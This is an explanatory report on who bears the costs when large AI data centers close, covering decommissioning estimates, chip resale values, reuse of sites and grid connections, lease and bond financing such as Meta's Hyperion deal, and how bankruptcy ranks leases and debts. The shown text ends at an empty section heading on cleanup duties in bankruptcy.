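# Who pays when large AI data centers close: decommissioning bonds, stranded costs and shutdown orders

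## AI data centers, their owners and the idea of financial assurance

An AI data center is a building or campus full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest draw as much power as a city. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks construction through satellite images and permits, says in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), would power around a million American homes. It expected several campuses to pass 1 GW during 2026.

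A campus of this size costs tens of billions of dollars. If it closes early, someone has to remove the equipment, absorb the unpaid loans and keep paying for power lines that no longer serve anyone. Decommissioning means closing a facility permanently, removing its equipment and hazardous materials, and leaving the site safe or reusable. Financial assurance is money or a third party's promise, secured in advance, to cover an obligation if the responsible company does not. American regulators have long required it of oil and gas drillers but have only begun to require it of data centers.

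### The parts of a campus and how long they last

The computers stand in racks, which are cabinets that hold AI chips, ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. Other equipment on the site keeps them running. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse in a satellite image: cooling units beside the buildings or on their roofs, rows of backup generators (usually diesel), and a substation, which connects the site to the grid. Utilities also build or enlarge transmission lines and power plants outside the site to supply it.

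The investment research firm Bernstein priced these parts in October 2026, according to Eastmoney's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026). The total was $39.5 billion for a 1 GW campus with about 3,557 racks of Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's newest system. The table lists Bernstein's cost for each part and the part's approximate working life.

| Part | Working life | Cost per GW |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | 2 to 6 years | $26.8 billion |
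| Cooling plant | 10 to 20 years | $1.8 billion |
| Power supply and other mechanical and electrical plant | 10 to 20 years | $6.4 billion |
| Land and buildings | 30 years or more (buildings) | $4.5 billion |
| Lines and power plants outside the fence | 30 years or more | not in the estimate |

The lives in the top row are accounting lives. Google writes off its servers over six years, Amazon over five, Meta over four to five, and Microsoft over two to six. A well-maintained server can run for longer, perhaps ten years. Operators usually replace chips because better ones are available, since a campus has a fixed supply of power and its operator earns more by giving that power to newer hardware. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress said Vera Rubin's throughput per megawatt was thirty times that of the preceding generation. That is the seller's own figure,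 but even a small fraction of that gain would be enough reason to replace working machines.

The annual cost of a data center depends heavily on how long its computing equipment lasts. Epoch AI modeled a data center with 1 GW of computing equipment and estimated that it would cost about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years, and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

Grid upgrades have a useful life of 30 years, compared with two to five years for servers, according to *Electricity Affordability and Reliability*, a guide for state policymakers (Gerow, 2026). A utility that builds a line for a data center is therefore counting on its customer to replace its chips at least five times over the line's life.

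### Who owns them

Many of the largest campuses belong to hyperscalers, the few companies that run computing at enormous scale (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle). NVIDIA expects the top five to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026. Smaller specialists called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, buy AI chips and rent them out. The companies that develop the best-known models are often tenants. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent computing from hyperscalers. Epoch AI notes that the arrangement at any given site is often secret.

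A single campus can involve several of these parties. At SoftBank Energy's Portsmouth campus, NVIDIA has secured the land, power and building shells for an initial 4.25 GW, and OpenAI will use the computers. NVIDIA says the site could go through several generations of chips over 20 years. It told investors that it lends its own credit to such projects because the AI labs are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit profiles can support. The best-known company at a campus may therefore not be the one that owes the cleanup or the power bill, or the one best able to pay.

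### An illustrative campus

It helps to have one fixed example. The campus below is an assumption, not a real site:

- It has a contract for 1,000 MW of grid power, lasting 14 years.
- It costs $50 billion to build, of which $30 billion goes on chips and servers and $20 billion on everything else.
- It closes at the end of year 5, with nine years of the power contract left to run.

The $50 billion figure can be compared with estimates from 2026, which range widely. Epoch AI's typical figure is $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, the measure closest to contracted grid power. Its figure is $38 billion per gigawatt of power for computing equipment alone, since cooling and other overheads use part of a site's supply. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke in August of $60 billion per gigawatt, with $40 billion going to NVIDIA. Bu reports in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* that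 Bernstein estimated $47.3 billion in June, made up of $32.3 billion for racks and $15 billion for the physical plant.

Mujtaba reports in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* that the chairman of the manufacturer Foxconn also gave a figure of $47 billion. This is probably not independent confirmation, since his rack count, rack price and electricity bill all match Bernstein's. By October Bernstein had cut its total to $39.5 billion, mostly because it expected memory and storage to cost less. The assumed $50 billion is in the upper half of the range. The $30 billion for chips is close to both Bernstein estimates, while the $20 billion for the rest is on the high side.

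The length of the power contract is also plausible. Ohio's terms for large data centers, approved in 2025, bind the customer while its demand ramps up and for at least eight years after that, according to Columbia Law School's *Decommissioning Data Centers*.

Suppose the owner writes off the chips over five years and everything else over an average of 20, in equal yearly steps. If the campus closes at the end of year 5, the chips have a book value of zero and the rest of the campus has a book value of $15 billion. That $15 billion is the part of the spending that the owner still hoped to earn back, and almost all of it is in things that cannot easily be moved. It is different from salvage value, which is what the equipment, materials or buildings would fetch in a sale.

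### Four costs of closure

People who worry about abandoned data centers often have different costs in mind. There are at least four, and different parties pay them if nobody has planned for them.

When a data center closes, someone must remove the racks and cabling, drain the diesel tanks, and dispose of batteries and refrigerants. Some cooling systems use PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. ReImagine Appalachia, a regional network that came to the subject through the cleanup of abandoned coal mines, points out that nondisclosure agreements may keep a community from knowing which of these substances are on a site. If the operator is gone, the work falls to the landowner, or else to local or state government. Otherwise, the buildings are left standing. Older data centers that lost their owners often stayed vacant for long periods, with only a few guards and maintenance workers.

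*Grid investment left unpaid.* A utility recovers the cost of a new line or substation over decades through its customers' bills. If the customer that prompted the work leaves, the remainder becomes a stranded cost, which is spending on a long-lived asset that can no longer be recovered because the expected use has ended or never began. Unless a rule prevents it, the utility's other customers pay the remainder. They often share the expense even while the data center is open, because utilities have traditionally spread the cost of upgrades across all customers. Gerow cites an estimate that data centers have already passed $4 billion of transmission costs to ratepayers in PJM, a large regional power market.

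When a campus closes, lenders lose the money it cannot repay, landlords lose rent, and the county loses any property tax it had not already waived to attract the project.

*Service lost to users.* When a data center closes, its users lose the computing it provided, and its revenue is a rough guide to the size of that loss. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, models a 100 MW data center and estimates that it earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. At the same rate, a 1,000 MW campus would earn nearly $2 billion a month. Revenue falls steeply as the chips age, to perhaps a tenth of that level or a little more before the owner replaces them. Users lose little if other data centers have room for their work, but if every cloud is full, as NVIDIA said of its own chips in August 2026, they may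 have nowhere to move it.

Adding these four together would give a misleading cost of closure. Clearing a site takes new labor and money, while an unpaid loan is money that was spent years ago, and closure only settles who loses it. The people exposed also differ in whether they accepted the risk. A bank that lends to a data center chose the risk and charged interest for it, but a household that shares a utility with the data center did neither, nor did the township that inherits the diesel tanks. The case for making operators set money aside is strongest for site clearance and grid investment, where the people exposed never agreed to the risk.

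### Three ways to close

Which of these bills dominates depends on why the campus closes.

Obsolescence gives the most warning. At the end of year 5, the owner of the illustrative campus has to decide whether to buy another $30 billion or so of chips, and may prefer to put them somewhere else. ReImagine Appalachia sees a precedent in the bitcoin mines of Kentucky, which had nearly a fifth of the country's bitcoin computing power in 2022. As in an AI data center, most of the money had gone into the machines. When the machines became outdated, many operators found it cheaper to abandon the site and rebuild elsewhere, leaving unpaid debts and electronic waste.

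ReImagine Appalachia concedes some limits to the comparison, including that many of the mines were little more than trailers and shipping containers. A large campus also has a big grid connection that others would want, which most of the mines lacked. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay in starting up costs a 100 MW American data center more than $500 million in lifetime value. A site that already has power should therefore find a buyer, as long as demand for computing holds up.

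An owner goes bankrupt when demand does not hold up, or when it has borrowed too much to wait for demand. Its chips may still work, but it runs out of money just as the bills for closing the site arrive. A slump that ruins one operator will probably also weaken others that might have bought the site. NVIDIA is more optimistic, arguing that its chips can go to other customers if one fails. That is surely right while chips are scarce, but nobody has tested it in a glut.

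A shutdown order is a binding government instruction to stop running some or all of the computers at an operating facility. Unlike obsolescence or bankruptcy, which leave a campus that its owner no longer wants or can no longer afford, an order can close one that is making money. The owner may be solvent, the chips current and the customers paying, so lost service and lost income are likely to outweigh all other costs. If the order is partial or temporary, the site may not need clearing, but the power contract and the loans remain in force.

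### Why a company may ignore part of the bill

Making the operator liable for cleanup may be enough, without special rules, if the operator has the assets to pay, because a company that expects to pay will plan accordingly. A party with too few assets to pay for the harm or costs it causes is called judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the standard analysis by the legal scholar and economist Steven Shavell, showed that such a party behaves as though the harm were no larger than its assets. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one.

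Shavell's model is short. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of a loss, which falls as care rises, and *L* the size of the loss. The best level of care for society is the one that minimizes

*x + p(x)L*,

the cost of care plus the expected loss. Now give the company assets of *y*, less than *L*, and make it liable for any loss it causes. If it is indifferent to risk, it minimizes

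*x + p(x)y*

instead. Each dollar of care saves the company less than it saves everyone together, so it stops spending too soon. If *y* is small enough it takes no care at all.

In a hypothetical example, a company has $20 million in assets and a one in five chance that its site will need a $100 million cleanup. If that happens, the company pays $20 million and the public pays $80 million. Spending $3 million on better fuel storage would cut the chance to one in ten. This would be worthwhile overall because it would reduce expected cleanup costs by $10 million. But the company's own expected costs would fall by only $2 million (a tenth of its $20 million), so it does not buy the storage.

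The same gap distorts the decision to build. Suppose the project is expected to make a $10 million profit before cleanup, and the expected cleanup cost is $20 million. Society would lose money on the project, but the company goes ahead because it expects to pay only $4 million of the cleanup.

The problem is worse for data centers than for the accidents Shavell describes, for two reasons. First, he treats the size of the loss as fixed, but the designer of a campus can make it more or less expensive to dismantle. If spending $10 million at the start would cut the eventual cleanup cost from $100 million to $60 million, the company with $20 million would gain nothing from doing so, because it could not pay either bill. Second, he takes the company's assets as given, but owners can keep them low by paying out profits as they arrive or by placing each campus in a separate project company.

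Shavell shows that a company has little reason to insure itself against a liability larger than its assets. If it has $20 million at stake and faces a $100 million liability, four-fifths of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses it would never have borne. He proves that a company indifferent to risk buys no coverage when its assets are below the possible loss, and that a cautious one buys none if its assets fall below a certain level. Financial assurance therefore generally has to be compulsory, because the companies that most need it from the public's point of view are the least inclined to buy it.

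Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that requiring companies to hold minimum assets or liability insurance can improve both their decisions about whether to take part in a risky activity and the care they take, but may also keep out companies with few assets whose projects were worth having. Compulsory insurance tends to strengthen a company's incentive to take care when the insurer can observe what the company does, and to weaken it when the insurer cannot. Site clearance looks like a case where the insurer can, since an inspector can count batteries and fuel tanks. An insurer would find it much harder to tell whether an AI company will still have paying customers in year 5.

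Some owners have the assets to pay for closure. A hyperscaler that owns a campus directly, and is liable for it with all its assets, already faces the full cost, so making it set money aside would add expense for little gain. Ohio's terms follow this reasoning and require financial assurance only from data centers with weak credit. The weakness of this approach is that a utility judges its customer's credit when the contract begins, but the bill for leaving may come due many years later, when the company's finances are very different.

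## What it costs to close and clear a site

Clearing a large AI data center would probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which is only about 1% of what the campus cost to build but far more than most townships could pay. The figure has to come from engineers' estimates because there is hardly any experience to draw on. Several local officials and others interviewed for the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* knew of no data center that had shut down or been formally decommissioned.

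Contractors clear data centers much smaller than a 1,000 MW campus, which may have 600 generators. Powerhouse Systems' *Data Center Decommissioning Case Study* describes a 10,000 square foot facility in San Diego where the company removed four backup power units and twenty cooling units, lifted out two diesel generators by crane and demolished the walls around them.

### The steps of a closure

A closure starts with an inventory. One checklist, *Data Center Decommissioning Plan*, calls for the rack location, make, model and serial number of every machine, and a separate plan for leased equipment. Before anyone moves a rack, staff wipe or shred the drives, usually following federal guidance on erasing data. Workers then drain fluids and remove batteries so that they don't cut into equipment that is live or full of fluid. After that they remove the heavy equipment, and finally the buildings.

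| Step | Main hazards | Main federal rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe and remove servers | Confidential data; lead, mercury and cadmium | Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the main federal waste law |
| Drain cooling systems | Refrigerants, some containing PFAS; glycol | Clean Air Act ban on venting refrigerants; Clean Water Act limits on discharges |
| Remove batteries | Lead, acid, lithium-ion fires | RCRA's universal waste rule; federal rules for shipping hazardous materials |
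| Empty diesel tanks, remove generators | Fuel leaking into soil and water | Clean Water Act spill rules; RCRA closure rules for underground tanks |
| Strip electrical plant | Insulating oil | RCRA's used oil rules |
| Demolish buildings, if nobody reuses them | Dust, rubble, asbestos in older buildings | Clean Air Act asbestos rule; state landfill rules |
| Restore the land | Muddy runoff, contaminated soil | Clean Water Act stormwater permits; the Superfund law for contamination |

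Under RCRA, a discarded server may count as hazardous waste if too much lead or another toxic metal leaches out of it in a standard test. Lighter rules apply to circuit boards sent for recycling and to batteries, which a site can usually store for up to a year under the universal waste rule. Anyone closing an underground fuel tank has to empty it, clean it and check the surrounding soil for leaks. ReImagine Appalachia counts 25 states that also regulate electronics recycling, although many of them wrote their laws for household televisions and computers.

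These rules mostly govern how an owner handles waste once the work is under way. They do not require the owner of a closed data center to strip and demolish it. That duty has to come from a lease, a permit or a local ordinance.

### What the published estimates include

The most detailed public estimate comes from Canada, where a company called Planus plans to build the Synapse campus in Olds, Alberta. The campus would have ten data centers of 100 MW, each with its own gas-fired power plant. Alberta's utility regulator requires an independent estimate of the cost of removing the power plants, and *Synapse Data Center Power Generating Facilities Decommissioning and Reclamation Plan* (van Wijk, 2026) provides it. The estimate excludes the data halls but includes all 600 backup generators, each of about 2.3 MW.

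The estimate for one of the ten plants, in Canadian dollars, breaks down as follows:

- $1.3 million for a survey of hazardous materials, draining fluids, official notices and engineering
- $0.3 million for preparing the site and cutting off the power
- $6.7 million for removing turbines, boilers, cooling equipment and other machinery
- $1.4 million for removing switchgear, batteries, control systems, cables and 60 backup generators
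- $4.4 million for demolishing the building and foundations, removing buried pipes, grading the land and replacing topsoil
- $2.2 million for waste disposal
- $1.3 million for managing the project

Direct and indirect costs add up to C$17.6 million per plant, or C$176 million for all ten. Because the design is still at an early stage, van Wijk also gives a high estimate of C$290 million, 65% above this base, and the plan recommends that amount as security. The plan refers to a 30% contingency, but the base figure doesn't include one, so any contingency must be part of the 65%.

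Most of the excluded items would add to the cost. They include groundwater monitoring, legal and permitting fees, extra costs for winter work and, most importantly, investigating or cleaning up contaminated soil. With 600 diesel generators on the site, soil contamination could easily be the largest unknown. The restoration standard is also modest. The land was prime farmland, but the town has rezoned it for light industry, so the plan only has to make it fit for industrial use.

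Company accounts may also provide evidence of removal costs. When a company has a legal duty to remove something, US accounting rules require it to record the estimated future cost as an asset retirement obligation. A tenant that has promised its landlord to strip out a data hall must record this cost. A company that owns its land may record nothing if no permit or ordinance requires it to clear the site, even though the building will need just as much work. A low figure in the annual report of a data center landlord such as Equinix or Digital Realty could therefore reflect few legal duties rather than low removal costs.

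Discounting shrinks the figure further, because the company records today's value of a bill due decades from now. At an interest rate of 6%, a $200 million removal due in 30 years is recorded as about $35 million. A large technology company may also combine data centers with offices and other property in one obligation. These practices don't make the accounts wrong, but a county that wants to know the cost of clearing one campus next year needs an engineer's estimate. If the county passes an ordinance requiring removal, that creates a legal duty for the owner, and the cost should begin to appear in its accounts.

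### The bill for the illustrative campus

The cost of a closure can be written as

*net cost = removal + disposal + restoration + oversight + contingency − salvage value.*

The Synapse estimate supplies most of the unit costs for the illustrative campus of 1,000 MW and $50 billion. Each turbine building in the estimate covers 87,480 square feet, which works out to about C$50 per square foot for demolition and restoration and about C$25 for waste disposal, or $36 and $18 at an assumed exchange rate of 72 US cents. Project management adds 8%.

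The cost of clearing a site depends heavily on its floor area, which varies. ReImagine Appalachia says that the largest AI data centers can reach four million square feet. The high case below uses that figure, and the low case assumes half of it. The low case also assumes that removing a rack costs $5,000, and the high case assumes $10,000. Both cases use the 3,557 racks in Bernstein's model of a 1 GW campus.

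| Item | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | $18 million | $36 million | Assumed cost per rack |
| Survey, fluids, cutting off power | $12 million | $24 million | Synapse cost; doubled in high case |
| Electrical plant, batteries, generators | $10 million | $20 million | Synapse cost; doubled in high case |
| Cooling plant | $24 million | $48 million | Half or all of the Synapse machinery cost |
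| Demolition and restoration | $72 million | $144 million | $36 per square foot |
| Disposal | $36 million | $72 million | $18 per square foot |
| Oversight | $14 million | $28 million | 8% of the items above |
| Contingency | $56 million | $242 million | 30% or 65% of everything above |
| **Total before salvage** | **$242 million** | **$614 million** | |

These numbers are rough. The demolition rate is probably too high, because a turbine hall has heavier foundations than a data hall. But a data hall contains more electrical equipment, and the total includes nothing for contaminated soil.

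Even so, the total would have to be far too low for clearing the site to be a major expense for a working data center. It comes to between 0.5% and 1.2% of what the campus cost to build. Even the high case is less than ten days' revenue at the rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated for a new data center. A solvent operator could easily pay it, but a bankrupt one, or a project company with no assets left, could not.

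On paper, whether closure has a net cost depends almost entirely on the resale value of the campus's five-year-old computers. With no salvage, closure would cost $614 million in the high case. The campus bought $30 billion of chips and servers, and selling them for 2.1% of their original price would cover that cost. At 10%, the sale would bring in $3 billion, leaving a surplus of about $2.8 billion in the low case.

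The same is true of the power plants at Olds. Van Wijk estimates that their turbines and scrap steel would sell for about C$230 million. That would leave a surplus of C$54 million under the base estimate and a shortfall of C$60 million under the high one. The recommended security makes no deduction for salvage. EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, published a similarly cautious estimate for removing a small solar plant. The engineers counted only the scrap value of steel and copper, which can be sold in almost any market.

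### What used AI chips are worth

Used AI chips sold for high prices in 2026, although quotes differed widely. Barkr, which values collateral for lenders, put the H100, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2023, at $25,000 to $30,000 in April and the older A100 at $10,000 to $15,000 (*GPU Resale vs Rental*, 2026). Two companies in the used equipment trade gave lower prices. HOBI's *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth* reports $15,000 to $20,000 for retired H100-class chips, and Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) gives $2,800 to $4,500 for A100s, less than a third of Barkr's price.

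Some of the gap may reflect different versions of the same chip, since Barkr finds that memory capacity affects the price more than raw speed does. The market is also young. A dedicated marketplace for used H100s and A100s opened only in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

Barkr describes a typical pattern in which a chip loses 30% to 40% of its list price in the first year and then holds its value for another two to four years, until some point between year 3 and year 5. The illustrative campus closes at the end of year 5, when even this fairly optimistic account gives no reason to expect a stable price.

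Sellers may also get less than these quotes suggest because clearing a site takes equipment out of a working data center, which lowers its value. Barkr treats a server running in a data center with secure power as a different asset from the same server in a warehouse, and warns that valuing the hardware alone overstates what uninstalled machines will fetch.

The greater risk is that many sites close at once. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains why this could ruin the market for used chips. A used chip is worth little to anyone without power, cooling, networking and the skill to run it, so the likely buyers are mostly other data center operators. In a slump, those companies have spare chips to sell too. New, more efficient chips also reduce the value of old ones. Once the power to run an old chip costs more than its output would sell for, the chip is worth almost nothing, even if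 it still works.

Events in 2026 went against part of this argument. Princeton CITP had pointed to H100 rental rates that had fallen about 70% from their peak, and expected NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips to make H100s uneconomical in data centers short of power. Demand rose instead. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that rental prices recovered and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open until August or September 2026. Barkr's index of resale prices reached a record in March, 18% above its level in July 2024. MPAK's *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (2026) reports that by September, Blackwell B200s were selling for more than they had at launch a year earlier.

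But old chips are easiest to sell in a shortage, and high prices then are a poor guide to prices in a glut. Used H100s reached $50,000 in mid-2024 and then fell sharply as supply caught up, according to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*. The resale market is also small compared with a single large campus. Standard Mobile Company estimated the resale value of all the business GPUs (the main type of AI chip) that AI upgrades displaced in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion. The illustrative campus alone would put on sale equipment that had cost $30 billion.

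The resale value of the chips also depends on why the site closes. An owner that leaves because its chips are obsolete has already judged them not worth the electricity. A bankrupt owner is likely to be selling at the same time as others. A shutdown order for a single site could release modern chips into a healthy market, but an order covering many sites would add to the supply of chips and remove places where buyers could use them. American export rules forbid sales to China, where prices are highest. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found servers on offer there for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price.

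Finally, the proceeds from selling the chips may belong to someone else. Lenders often take chips as security, as they did when CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its H100s in 2023, and some operators lease their chips from a separate company. A lender can then take the chips, the most valuable part of the campus, and leave the diesel tanks behind. It is therefore prudent to assume the chips have no salvage value when setting aside money for cleanup. On that assumption, the net cost of clearing the illustrative campus is $242 million to $614 million.

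### Reusing the buildings and the grid connection

Reuse is a more dependable way to reduce the bill. If a new occupant wants the buildings but none of the equipment, the site doesn't need demolition, restoration or most of the disposal, and the cost falls to roughly $90 million in the low case and $230 million in the high case. If another data center operator moves in and keeps the cooling and electrical plant as well, the cost falls to about $40 million in the low case and $110 million in the high case.

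The law firm Taft argues in *Decommissioning Security for Data Centers and Other Commercial Development* that a broad decommissioning requirement is harder to justify for data centers than for wind farms or oil wells, because the buildings often keep their value. A powered shell (a finished building with a power supply but no computers) has strong floors, utility connections and good road access, so it could become a warehouse or light industrial building once the servers are gone. Taft accepts that specialized cooling and electrical systems could be expensive to remove if no new user appears.

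The Sabin Center at Columbia Law School is more pessimistic, noting that modern data centers can cover millions of square feet and that their specialized design makes them hard to sell or lease for other uses. Potomac Local's *Prince William Chair Advances Data Center Decommissioning Framework* reports that a resident at a county meeting in Virginia made a similar point about buildings with stories 37 feet high.

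A data center's height makes it hard to turn into offices or housing, but a modern distribution warehouse is about as tall. Size may also matter less than it first appears, because a campus such as Synapse has several buildings that could go to different tenants. Location is a bigger problem for Taft's argument. Developers increasingly choose sites for their access to power, and a warehouse company has little use for four million square feet far from its customers. It also would not pay much for a 1,000 MW grid connection. The shell is therefore worth most to another data center operator, and the chance of finding one is good while computing is scarce but poor after a slump. Taft's case is convincing for a medium-sized building near a city, but the Sabin Center's caution seems a safer guide when planning for a remote 1,000 MW campus.

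The grid connection may outlast both the computers and the demand for them. Barkr cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research that puts the typical wait for a connection in congested areas at five to seven years. That wait makes an existing connection valuable if the utility lets a buyer take over the capacity.

Columbia Law School suggests that state or local governments could acquire abandoned data centers. A state could run the computers itself or use the transmission lines for new renewable energy projects. Running the computers seems the weaker option if the campus closed because it was obsolete. The state would have five-year-old chips and a very large electricity bill, or would have to spend about another $30 billion to replace the chips. Buying a data center could make more sense after a bankruptcy, when the chips may still be useful and the price may be low.

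Old coal plants offer a precedent for reusing the power lines. Across the United States, former coal sites now connect solar and wind farms to the grid or house large batteries, which saves building new lines. A data center's connection is harder to reuse this way because it was approved to bring power in, while a coal plant's was designed and approved to send power out. The same wires and transformers can generally carry power both ways, but the grid operator would still need to study and approve a solar or wind farm's exports. A factory or another data center could use the connection with little change. If no such customer comes, the lines remain in place and the utility still has to recover their cost.

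## Leases, lenders and bankruptcy: who is left with the bill

Several companies share a typical AI campus, and each has agreed to pay a different part of the costs. The developer usually creates a special-purpose company to own only that project and keep its debts separate from the developer's own. This company borrows the money, signs the leases and holds the permits. If the project fails, creditors can take the campus but generally cannot pursue the developer's other property.

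### The companies behind one campus

| Party | What it usually owes | How it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Property tax; often the cost of contamination nobody else pays for | By selling, if anyone will buy |
| Developer | A finished building, sometimes with a promise to cover overruns | When construction ends and its promises expire |
| Special-purpose company | The loan, the permit conditions and often the power bill | By default or bankruptcy |
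| Lender | Any part of the loan it has not yet paid out | By selling the loan, or declining to take the site |
| Tenant | Rent, and any clearing the lease requires | At the end of a lease term, or in bankruptcy |
| Chip owner | Payments on its own loan, and removal of its machines | When its contract with the user ends |

Contracts vary, and one company can fill several of these roles. The developer can also sell the special-purpose company to a financially weaker owner, as some oil companies have done with old wells.

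Superfund, the federal contamination law, exempts lenders from liability for cleanup if they hold a property only as security and stay out of running it. A lender can keep the exemption after foreclosing if it tries to sell promptly. But a lender that expects a contaminated site to cost more than it is worth may never foreclose, which leaves the site with a company that has no money.

Tenants find it harder to leave early. Oracle sent the developer of a planned New Mexico campus a notice of force majeure (an event outside its control), seeking to excuse or postpone its obligations because the power supply was delayed. People familiar with the project's $18 billion loan said Oracle would owe rent even if the power never arrived, according to Wallstreetcn's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* (2026).

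If a tenant is financially weak, lenders look for a stronger company to back its obligations. At the Lake Mariner campus in New York, the developer TeraWulf leases space to Fluidstack, a young cloud company. Compute Law Blog's *Bonds backed by AI data center revenue (securitization)* reports that Google has promised to cover about $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's rent, which helped TeraWulf raise $3.2 billion.

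The chips often have separate lenders. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion loan to Elon Musk's xAI. If xAI defaults, the lenders can take over its 200,000-chip Colossus cluster near Memphis and rent it to other AI companies until they recover their money. McNulty doubts they would want to, because chips fail constantly and a cluster's value depends on the engineers who know how to keep it running. Still, a right like this makes a campus more likely to stay open after a default.

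### Meta's Hyperion campus

Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, is an example of how these promises work together. Meta began building it and in October 2025 moved it into a joint venture, owned 80% by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and 20% by Meta. Meta (2025) put the development cost at about $27 billion, which covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment but not the computers. Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion.

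Most of the money came from about $27 billion in bonds, due in 2049, issued by a special-purpose company called Beignet. The bond manager PIMCO bought roughly $18 billion of them, according to Compute Law Blog, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Compute Law Blog reports that debt supplied over 90% of the financing, whereas data center lenders typically advance 65% to 70% of a property's value.

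Lenders accepted such a thin cushion because of Meta's promises. Its leases start in 2029 and run for four years, with options to extend them to 20 years in total. Four years is short for leases on this scale, which typically last at least ten, according to Bisnow, a property news outlet. Meta (2026) reports in its quarterly filing that rent for the initial terms totals $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year.

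Four years of rent would repay little of the debt. *Study*, an investor's analysis of the deal by findvalue23, reports $27.3 billion in bonds at 6.58% interest. If the venture repaid them in equal yearly payments over the 20 years the leases could last, it would pay about $2.5 billion a year and still owe about $24 billion after year 4.

Meta therefore also gave a residual value guarantee, which is a promise to make up a fall in the asset's value. It covers the first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends or does not renew a lease, and certain other conditions are met, it pays

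*payment = G − V, or nothing if V is greater than G,*

where *V* is the property's fair value at the time and *G* is an agreed threshold. Across the campus, *G* starts at about $28 billion and falls over time.

Suppose Meta leaves the whole campus in 2033, and assume the venture then owes $24 billion and the threshold has fallen to $25 billion. The table shows what each party would receive.

| Outcome in 2033 | Meta pays | Bondholders receive | Left for the venture's owners |
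|---|---|---|---|
| Campus worth $30 billion | Nothing | $24 billion | $6 billion |
| Campus worth $10 billion | $15 billion | $24 billion | $1 billion |
| Campus worth $10 billion, guarantee fails | Nothing | $10 billion | Nothing |

With the guarantee in force, Meta bears most of a fall in value and the owners bear the rest. Bondholders could lose only if Meta cannot pay, one of the conditions is not met, the threshold falls faster than the debt, or an appraiser overvalues the campus. For example, if the appraisal is $14 billion but a buyer offers only $10 billion, Meta pays $11 billion, and the venture is $3 billion short of what it owes.

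Meta can probably afford to pay the guarantee. Its filing puts the maximum loss on the venture at $45.99 billion. The guarantee makes up about $28 billion of that, close to the $26.8 billion Meta earned in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Meta records no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment improbable.

The arrangement costs more than borrowing directly. findvalue23 compares the bonds' 6.58% with 5.44% on bonds that Meta had issued itself, a difference of about $300 million a year on the full amount. In return, Meta can leave after four years and keeps the venture's debt off its balance sheet.

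None of this money is for Richland Parish. If the campus had to be cleared, the cost might lower its fair value and so increase Meta's payment, but that payment would go to the venture, which has bondholders to repay. The parish would need a permit condition or a contract of its own to claim any of it.

### What bankruptcy does to leases and debts

An American company can file under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code, which usually lets its managers run the business while they renegotiate its debts. Under Chapter 7, a trustee sells the company's assets. Either way, creditors must stop trying to collect as soon as the company files. Regulators can still enforce health and safety laws, but they generally cannot collect money that the company already owed them.

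The company can then choose which contracts to keep. To keep a lease, it has to pay any missed rent and meet all the lease's terms. If it rejects the lease, the law treats this as a breach that happened just before the filing, so the landlord's claim for lost rent is grouped with the other unsecured debts from before the filing. A business tenant has 120 days to decide, and a court can add 90.

Congress also limited what the landlord can claim. Apart from rent already due, the landlord can claim at most one year's rent or the rent for 15% of the remaining term (up to three years), whichever is greater. If a tenant has ten years left on a data center lease at $1 billion a year, the landlord loses up to $10 billion of rent but can claim only $1.5 billion. If unsecured creditors recover 20 cents on the dollar, the landlord receives $300 million.

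The landlord's lenders therefore care a great deal about guarantees. Courts have generally not let a solvent guarantor use the limit on the landlord's claim to reduce what it owes, so a guarantee from Google or Meta can be worth far more than the claim against the tenant. The limit also does not apply to power contracts, so a utility can claim its full loss, but it ranks with the unsecured creditors unless it holds collateral.

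If the special-purpose landlord goes bankrupt instead, a tenant already using the buildings can usually stay until the lease ends, even if the landlord rejects it. The campus may keep running under a new owner while the lenders and investors absorb the loss.

When a company's property is sold, the money generally goes out in this order:

1. Secured lenders, up to the value of their collateral
2. The costs of the bankruptcy, including rent and power used after the filing
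3. Certain favored debts, such as some wages and taxes
4. Unsecured creditors, including landlords and utilities whose contracts the company rejected
5. Shareholders

Cleanup has no fixed place on this list. A court may treat it as a cost of the bankruptcy, as an unsecured debt, or as a duty that the company must perform regardless of what its creditors receive.

### Cleanup duties in bankruptcy

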